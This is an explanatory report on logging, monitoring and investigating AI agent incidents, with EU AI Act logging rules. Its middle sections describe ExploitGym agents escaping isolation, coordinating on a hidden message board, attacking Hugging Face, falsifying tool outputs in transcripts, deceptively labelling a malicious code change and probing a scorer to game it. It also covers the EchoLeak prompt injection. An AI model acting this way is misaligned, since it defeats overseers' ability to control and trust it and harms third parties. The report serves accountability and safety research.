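Sauron catches more faults than the detector in the first row, but fewer of its alarms would be correct, because it wrongly flags twice as many good runs. When bad runs are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few faults. If 1 run in 10,000 were bad, half of the first detector's alarms would be correct only if it wrongly flagged about one good run in 11,000.

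Reading every alarm may take more time than the shop has. If each took half an hour, as the TRAIL traces did, 10,089 alarms would take more than 5,000 hours. A reviewer would also read about 111 false alarms for every real one, and might start dismissing alarms without checking them properly. The shop shouldn't automatically shut down an agent on every alarm, because that would interrupt almost 10,000 harmless runs to stop 90 harmful ones.

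The alarms still help people choose which runs to read. Someone who reads 200 of the million runs at random will probably find no harmful ones, since the expected number is 0.02. Among 200 flagged runs, the expected number is 1.8. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using a monitor this way, to rank runs for human review rather than to replace it.

A second detector can shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The combined check would miss 19 harmful runs instead of 10. Two language models that read the same trace are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller. A check against different evidence, such as the payment company's records, would probably help more.

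Anyone who can dismiss alarms can also hide failures by doing so. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend keeping the alarms in the audit trail, so that an outsider can notice if someone removes them.

The shop can check the 50-dollar rule with ordinary code that compares recorded refunds with recorded approvals, so it doesn't need to rely on a model's judgement. People could then spend their time on questions that need judgement, such as whether the agent misled a customer.

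## What did runtime records show when incidents were investigated?

Investigators have used runtime records to establish what agents did in far more detail than public reports gave. The records have been less useful for explaining why the agents did it. In the largest case below, some of the agents had also falsified parts of the records.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from a pilot's mistake to the way the airline is run. For agents, they propose three kinds of cause:

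- System factors stay the same from run to run. They include the training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

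An incident can have causes of all three kinds. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that refunds for loyal customers are already approved, and the agent refunds 80 dollars without asking a manager. The harness has no check for approvals, the message contains a false claim, and the model treats the claim as permission.

Ezell and colleagues then list the information that can reveal each kind of cause. The table below groups their 18 entries.

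| Category | Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Standing instructions, harness logs | Yes | No | No |
| Activity logs | User's prompts, outside information such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces, responses and actions, metadata such as times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, harness code and similar material | Yes | No | No |
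| System documentation and access | Settings, access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | Version, possible actions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state, errors | No | Yes | No |

A default OpenTelemetry trace of the refund contains none of the text, so an investigator with only that trace could hardly tell whether the agent had missed the 50-dollar rule, misread it or ignored it.

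Some of the table's entries seem too strict. It gives users' prompts no role in finding cognitive errors, but an investigator has to read a request to tell that an agent misread it. In Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant tests, a judge found the faulty step much less often when it couldn't read the agents' inputs.

Ezell and colleagues want only some of this information in every incident report, because much of it is private. They say a report should give the exact version of the model and system, any harmless settings, a link to the public card, a description of the tools, and redacted logs. Developers should keep the rest for investigators who ask, including complete logs, a list of changes for each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the run. For the refund, the tool's state would include how much of the customer's payment the shop still held.

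Public incident databases contain few runtime records. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases from news articles, which rarely include logs, so their categories can hide differences in cause. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. The vehicle braked unexpectedly in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other, but a database could easily file both as the same kind of collision.

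### What the public could learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's e-mail and documents. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Security researchers reported the problem in 2025, and Microsoft fixed it.

Ezell and colleagues tried to find its causes from the public advisories. They could identify a likely cause of each kind, but each left an important question open:

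| Kind of cause | What public information shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's software neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving | How the filters worked and why they failed |
| Contextual | The malicious e-mail was in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which kinds of e-mail would have worked |
| Cognitive | The model followed the hidden instructions | Whether it took them for the user's own request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway |

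The answer to the last question affects the fix. If the model mistook the attacker's text for the user's, Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly, but that would do little if the model had already identified the instructions as malicious.

To answer these questions, investigators would need logs of the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the output. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. Without that documentation, an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft removed the cause or only blocked the e-mails the researchers had tried. Even the model's reasoning might not settle the cognitive question, because it may not show what caused the model's behaviour.

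### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many left messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Some reached the internet, and hundreds then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

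OpenAI let outsiders examine the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found. METR evaluates what AI models can do and how they behave. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published on 26 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

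OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and the benchmark's role. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company responded.

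They had two main sources:

- A copy of the agents' main message board. It had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full reasoning text.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for the data they wanted and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

#### Were the transcripts complete?

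OpenAI first supplied a set of about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check this set against the message board, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15. OpenAI later found six with a more careful search, and estimated from its own larger test that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

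OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym run from those dates that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators repeated their check and concluded that the agents in the combined set had written well over 95 percent of the messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the combined set held a little over 90 percent of what the agents had done on the board.

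The investigators could make this check only because they had a second record, the board. Without it, they could easily have mistaken 285 long, detailed transcripts for a complete record of the incident. During the third visit, with the larger set, they also learned that agents had falsified some tool calls.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which ordinary telemetry records by default. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

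#### Using models to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in part. The investigators noticed some errors late. One agent had left out a large amount of data from a figure, and another had reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

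GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another company for the analysis would have reduced this worry, though that model would probably have made mistakes too.

### What the records showed

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. In outline, the records show these events:

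| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task asks other agents for help, and within hours more than 50 are exchanging messages |
| 9 | One agent begins to organise the work of many others |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posts them on the board |
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems, and hundreds of others join in |
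| 12 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

No single transcript contains this sequence. Ordinary traces would have recorded the 1,200 runs as separate trees with no shared identifier, because OpenAI never meant the agents to communicate. The investigators connected the runs afterwards by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

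Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they kept working for days. Their reasoning text explains why, because it repeatedly refers to a scorer that would read each transcript and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Someone who had only the tool calls would have had trouble making sense of the later work.

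Many agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this points to a fault in decision-making rather than understanding.

The tasks and the training were also factors. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also reviewed the training records of the model behind most of the attack and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become much more common during one training run, and that training had sometimes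 rewarded agents for getting around their limits.

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer so that they could trick it. METR bases this partly on a model's classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 percent as mainly motivated by learning about the scorer, and about 30 percent by finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the temptation if OpenAI's description is right, but would help much less if METR's is.

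### Falsified transcripts

Since agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, some looked for ways to falsify them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had falsified at least part of the record. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run in place of the one shown.

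All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts. But the search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, so the true number is probably higher, and they couldn't rule out subtler changes. They thought a successful large-scale falsification was unlikely, because they would have expected to find some less successful attempts as well.

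A hash chain or a signature would not have revealed any of this, because the output was already false when it reached the log. A separate record from the operating system might have shown which command really ran. However, some of these agents had escaped their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, so the recording software would have had to run outside that machine.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's finding of false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI was describing a different set of runs. METR guesses that a model scoring the agents would have read transcripts like the ones METR received.

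The agents also tried to delete earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success. They could edit some log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI produced the transcripts separately, so these edits didn't affect what the investigators read. This is good evidence for keeping an agent's record where the agent can't write to it.

### What the investigators could not establish

Several questions stayed open because of how and when OpenAI had kept the records:

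| Question | Why it stayed open |
|---|---|
| Why did so many agents stop early on 12 July? | Some transcripts lacked their endings, and the investigators didn't examine the last steps of the runs that stopped |
| Did agents delete or change messages on the board? | OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it |
| What did agents tell each other elsewhere? | Some used other boards and outside services that the copy didn't include |
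| What happened on the board before 6 July? | OpenAI had replaced the shared store, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then |
| Would the main model do the same in other conditions? | OpenAI had shut the model down, so nobody could run it again |

The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have changed the board much, because they saw several attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded. An earlier copy of the board would have given them better evidence for this conclusion.

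The last row involves a trade-off. Shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it prevents the most direct test of a suspected cause, which is to remove the cause and repeat the run. OpenAI could perhaps have allowed a few such tests in a sealed environment, but its reluctance is understandable because agents had already escaped from one it believed to be sealed.

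### The alerts before the attack

OpenAI had some of the evidence before the attack began. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual activity in the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the shared store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. The next day, OpenAI took the store offline after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI set up a new store, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not then know about the message board or understand its importance, although the staff who had looked into the June alert did know about it.

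Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through AI-assisted anomaly detection, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began to connect the attack with its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert.

The two companies had no trace identifier in common, so they matched their records through details that appeared in both. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

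OpenAI now runs software that monitors agents' reasoning, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running then. That is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate afterward, when it knew what to look for. The June alert had also reached people in time, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its procedure, and staff should now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

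### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning directly, so they paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what is noted in the report. METR also says that the investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

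A critic on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praises the investigators' work but argues that nobody should regard it as truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

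The criticism seems stronger against the investigation's scope than against its findings. The investigators published results that were awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts, and they pressed for more data until they could measure how much was missing. But their remit excluded the questions that bear most directly on OpenAI's responsibility, which concern its safeguards and its response to the early alerts. The public has mainly OpenAI's account of those matters. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it engaged those advisers itself.

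METR had asked for a more regular arrangement before the visits began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers carrying out the investigations or at least reviewing them.

### Could a system card have given warning?

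About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the public would not normally have had a card for it. Anyone who relied on cards might not have known that the model existed.

GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public, but in these tests it ran without its usual cybersecurity filters and with reduced safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. A card about the product that reported only the lower rate would have accurately described what customers could expect, but given little warning of what might happen inside OpenAI's research network.

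Other documents had described this kind of conduct. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to conceal this. Its examples include breaking out of isolated environments, using exploits to reach the internet, and erasing evidence. The report showed that agents sometimes do such things, but it gave little reason to expect that several hundred would do them together.

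OpenAI found the rise in cheating and unauthorised communication by going back through training records it already had. If it had done this in June, it could have put the results in an internal card for the people who decided whether to resume the tests.

### An agent's actions and its account of them

Most incidents are much smaller. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable.

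In a case like that, the harness's log would list the commands the agent sent and the responses that came back. The user might also ask the agent what went wrong, but the answer would be new text, generated from whatever part of the conversation is still in the model's input. If the agent replies that it misread a folder's name, this may be correct, or it may only be a plausible explanation for the damage. An apology is no better as evidence, since a model can apologize for a mistake it didn't make. The user should check the explanation against the logged commands, and should keep the log on another machine, because logs stored on the same computer may be lost if it won't start.

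The Hugging Face transcripts show the same problem. An agent proposed a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. One of the investigators' analysis agents summarised the episode without making clear that the label was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have made the episode sound worse than it was, because other agents had approved the change. METR calls the original agent's conduct straightforwardly malicious and deceptive. An investigator who relied on the label, or on either analysis agent's account, would have underestimated how serious the episode was.

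### What incident forms leave out

A form for reporting incidents tells developers what they need to record beforehand. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a form for attacks on AI agents should contain. They found no existing standard for such reports. European law requires some systems to keep logs, but it doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. They propose 17 fields:

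| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| The agent and its run | Messages; reasoning; sources and versions of data; data read and written; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy in practice |
| What the agent could do | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools used, with arguments and responses; effects on the operating system; agent's identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
| Links between agents | Planned arrangement of agents; actual arrangement; protocols for coordination; messages between agents |

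Three of these topics go beyond Ezell and colleagues' framework. A record of what an agent read from and wrote to its memory can show that an attacker planted something there weeks earlier. The chain of delegation can show where a harmful instruction entered. Messages between agents can reveal a failure that does not appear in any single agent's log.

Several fields come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened. For the Hugging Face attack, the design was thousands of isolated agents, but about 1,200 agents actually shared a message board. A reader would have learned a good deal about the incident by comparing those two entries.

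Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to include a field for authentication tokens so that investigators can tell whose permissions the agent used. But a report that contained working tokens could help another attacker, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face began with exposed credentials. An identifier for each token would serve the same purpose without giving anyone access.

An attacker might also cause an incident to make a competitor disclose confidential information, or hide data inside a long report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text, with more detail for courts and for people who need to reproduce the incident. Broad categories protect privacy, but they could recreate the weakness of today's public databases, in which incidents with different causes look the same.

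The paper also leaves open how much activity before and after an incident developers need to log. The period investigators examined in the Hugging Face case began on 26 June, but OpenAI dates the first message between its agents to 12 May, during training. A report form that covered only the days of the attack would have missed the period in which the agents began messaging each other.

The form by Pustozerova and colleagues has 17 fields, but none for stating which parts of the record are missing or doubtful. They do warn that agents may alter logs, and they recommend tamper-resistant storage. For the Hugging Face case, such a field could have listed three limits: the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, at least 96 of them contained false tool calls, and OpenAI had copied the board after agents gained control of the system. For the refund, the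 entry might be that the shop's software doesn't record approvals given by e-mail.

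## Who must keep agent logs, for how long, and who may read them?

From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. An agent that issues refunds is probably not high-risk. For now, how long the refund trace lasts and who can read it depend mostly on the shop's settings, its contracts and data protection law.

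### The case for activity logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, made much of the original governance case for logging what agents do. They argue that tests before release can't show how an agent will affect people, because users later connect the same model to different tools and give it different instructions. Governments and others therefore need to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper considers three ways to find out:

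- An agent identifier tells a bank, a website or another agent that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one.
- Real-time monitoring flags bad actions as they happen. It doesn't require anyone to store what the agent read or wrote.
- An activity log keeps some of the agent's inputs and outputs so that people can study them later.

Monitoring works only for problems that software can recognise at once. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job candidates over a long period. If it is slightly biased, the bias may be visible only when someone compares many decisions. Logs may therefore have to outlast the agent. If the company replaces the agent and continues the same work, investigators may have to combine the logs of both agents.

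Chan and colleagues want logs from both the company that runs the agent and the companies that provide its tools. The agent company's logs may be better for showing how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool providers' logs for showing the effects of the tool itself. In the refund example, these are the shop's trace and the payment company's records.

Chan and colleagues did not recommend that governments adopt these measures right away, because logs also let companies and governments watch people. The EU was already legislating on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference where their paper appeared.

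### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
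| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

All four apply only to high-risk systems. In the first three rows, the earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

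The Act has no separate logging rules for agents. A 2026 amendment names "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, so it doesn't make any agent high-risk. Refunds for kettles aren't in Annex III. An agent the shop used to rank job applicants would normally be high-risk. The company that sold the agent would be the provider, and the shop would be the deployer.

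Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. There is a good case for keeping a hiring agent's logs much longer, because any bias might take years to notice. Other laws can lengthen or shorten the period, and banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

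Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so the shop wouldn't have to keep spans that only another company holds. But Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers of models, tools and services on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The hiring agent's provider could use that agreement to obtain a supplier's records.

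#### The new dates

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus law of July 2026, postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but it did not change the wording of the duties. The European Commission must write matching requirements for machinery, including ones on keeping logs, into a separate law that will apply by 2 August 2028.

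The postponement also exempts more systems from the rules. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules take effect for it, the Act applies only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same system are also exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It is unclear how the exemption will apply to agents, which change often. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change of design, but rewriting one line of the instructions probably wouldn't. A provider that claims the exemption might need to show what has changed since the start date, and traces that record the agent's version and the model's dated name would help.

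### What must the logs contain?

Article 12 requires logging for three purposes: to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. It leaves the provider to work out which events to log for these purposes.

A default trace of the hiring agent might show 400 calls to a ranking tool and no errors, but nobody could use it to find out whether the agent ranked women lower than men. A regulator could reasonably decide that such a log doesn't serve the first purpose, even though the provider left out no field that Article 12 lists.

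The Act sets minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The table compares the fields listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* with OpenTelemetry's conventions.

| Required field | Could a trace supply it? |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Yes, from the span's times |
| Database that the system searched | Only if the tool's name or captured arguments identify it |
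| Input that led to a match | Only with content capture |
| People who verified the result | Not in a standard field |

The last row shows the same gap as the refund trace. A police force will have to log who checked a face match, but Article 12 doesn't require a log of who checked a hiring agent's rejection.

#### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European version

An international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may make these duties more specific. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard describes common capabilities, requirements and a "supporting information model" for logging events in AI systems. An information model sets out kinds of data and how they relate, so it would contain any list of fields. The abstract names no fields, so a company would have to buy the standard to compare it with OpenTelemetry's attributes.

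StandICT.eu lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, but *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives it a 2026 edition number. DIN lists the European version, EN ISO/IEC 24970, as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* links the European version to the AI Act and gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027.

If the standard appears on time, companies will have less than six months to apply it before the first logging duties start. They don't have to follow it, but if the EU formally recognises the standard for the Act, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on how to monitor systems after they are sold, which may clarify which events matter.

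#### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a framework for agentic AI. It is guidance, so unlike the AI Act, it doesn't create a legal duty to keep logs. Solozobov cites it as one sign that accountability is moving towards evidence from running systems and away from rules about models alone. The framework may be more relevant to the shop than the AI Act, because it doesn't depend on whether kettle refunds are on a list of high-risk uses.

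### Reporting incidents and inspecting logs

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as the provider establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An improper refund of $80 wouldn't qualify, but unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent could.

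The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Under Article 73, the provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. After OpenAI shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack, nobody could run it again, which shows why such a rule is useful. Article 73 would not normally have covered that model, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

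artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates the reporting duty to 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert agrees. In practice it may have little effect before December 2027. The duty covers only high-risk systems, the rules that define those systems don't apply yet, and the Act exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes later. The Commission published a draft reporting template in September 2025, with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

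Some authorities will be able to read logs without waiting for a report. The omnibus law made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also developed the underlying model. One example would be a recruitment agent that a model developer built on its own model and sold. The Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to retain data that they need to assess compliance. Such an order could keep a log past its normal deletion date, but only if the company hasn't already deleted it.

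### What the model's provider keeps

Unless the shop runs its own model, the model's supplier also receives the text of the refund conversation and may store a copy. Ezell and colleagues gave retention periods of 30 days and two years in a 2025 paper. Suppliers revise these terms, so the shop should go by its current contract, including any exceptions for text that the supplier flags as possible misuse.

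Under a zero-retention contract, the supplier agrees not to store the text after it has processed a request. Customers want this to protect business secrets. Chan and colleagues describe early versions from 2023 and 2024, under which some cloud companies still checked incoming requests for abuse. Google's "no-logging" terms at the time allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. A shop that signs such a contract should therefore ask whether the supplier can still keep logs, and for how long.

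Zero retention protects the customer's complaint from a leak at the supplier, but it leaves the shop with the only copy of the conversation. A customer who believes the shop altered its trace would have no second record of what the model received and wrote.

These contracts don't by themselves break the AI Act's retention rules, which cover only logs that a company controls. The company that supplies a model also isn't necessarily the provider of the high-risk system built with it. If the supplier keeps no logs, the hiring agent's provider and the shop have to make sure their own logs are good enough.

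### Personal data, trade secrets and passwords

A full trace of the refund could contain the customer's name and address, the shop's instructions to its agent, and perhaps a password the customer typed into the chat by mistake. If an agent has access to someone's files, its logs could contain almost anything in them. Chan and colleagues point out that such logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

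The GDPR limits how much personal data companies collect and how long they keep it. The AI Act doesn't override those limits, and both retention duties don't apply where data protection law requires something else. So the shop couldn't use the AI Act to justify keeping every conversation forever. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them after the omnibus law took effect.

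The shop has four main ways to reduce the conflict:

| Method | How it works for the refund | What an investigator may lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software removes names, card numbers and passwords before it saves the trace | Whatever the software removed, permanently | It misses unusual cases, such as a password inside a complaint |
| Separate storage | The text goes into one store and the spans into another | Nothing, until the shop deletes the text | A broken reference leaves text that nobody can match to a run |
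| Tiered access | Engineers can read durations, and the complaints team can read the text | Nothing, with the right permission | Administrators can usually read everything |
| Disclosure on request | Outsiders get only the records they ask for and can justify | Records they don't know about, or that the shop has deleted | The shop does the searching |

The best choice depends on the data. The shop should redact passwords, which investigators almost never need. The customer's complaint may be essential in a dispute, so it is better to store it separately and delete it on a fixed date. The shop should keep the order number, which helps match its records with the payment company's.

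On its own, disclosure on request is the weakest of the four. METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI for transcripts, and the first set covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity.

#### Who should be able to read how much?

Chan and colleagues classify access by how detailed the records are and how many of them a reader can get. A reader may see only statistics, records without names, or records that identify people. They may get every record, the results of approved searches, or particular records after giving a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues argue that each reader should have only the access they need to do their job.

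A consumer agency tracking how often agents pay refunds without approval needs only a monthly count. An auditor checking the 50-dollar rule needs each refund's amount and approval, but not the customer's name. A court settling one dispute needs the name and the conversation, but only for that refund. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third party could rule on requests for records that identify someone.

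They also describe how the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission routinely collects the names of traders with positions above a certain size, so that it can add up what each one holds through different brokers. Without names, one trader's large position would look like several moderate ones.

These limits matter more as people delegate more to agents. If someone's agent books their doctor's appointments, pays their bills and answers their messages, its log records much of their private life. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because a single company acting as intermediary can see everything its agents do. Governments might demand that data, or the company might misuse it. The paper suggests collecting less data about low-risk activities and, possibly, giving control of the data to trusts in which representatives decide on users' behalf. Collecting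 less is safer because it leaves less data to misuse.

### Agents that users run themselves

A person can download a model, run an agent on their own computer and keep no logs at all. The AI Act does little about this because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A business that runs a downloaded model for a high-risk purpose must keep all the logs itself, because they are all under its control.

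Chan and colleagues consider two other groups that could encourage logging. Companies that rent out computers could notice very large deployments of agents and ask the customer for proof of logging or similar measures. This wouldn't affect a small agent on a laptop. Tool providers could refuse requests from agents that lack a trusted identifier. The payment company, for example, could accept refund requests only from agents whose operators keep records.

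An agent could get around the second measure by using the payment company's website as a person would. Still, the approach seems more practical for refunds, because anyone moving money has to go through a payment company, whatever hardware their agent runs on.

Both measures would give a few companies more power. A handful of firms dominate the market for rented computing, so watching their customers would amount to watching much of society. If important services accepted only agents from approved companies, people might have to use one of those companies even if it logged far too much or didn't support their language.

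The paper suggests several ways to limit the damage. Standards could be voluntary at first. Governments could require identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens, or only for business use. Courts could consider good logging when deciding whether a user is liable. A non-profit could issue free identifiers, as Let's Encrypt does with the certificates that websites use for secure connections. That would let people run their own agents without losing access to services, but it would do little against criminals, who could get free identifiers too.

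### The refund trace seven months later

Suppose the agent paid the 80-dollar refund on 3 November 2026, after manager 14 approved it, and the shop's accountant questions it on 3 June 2027. The shop has a zero-retention contract with its model supplier, so what the accountant can learn depends on how the shop set up its own records.

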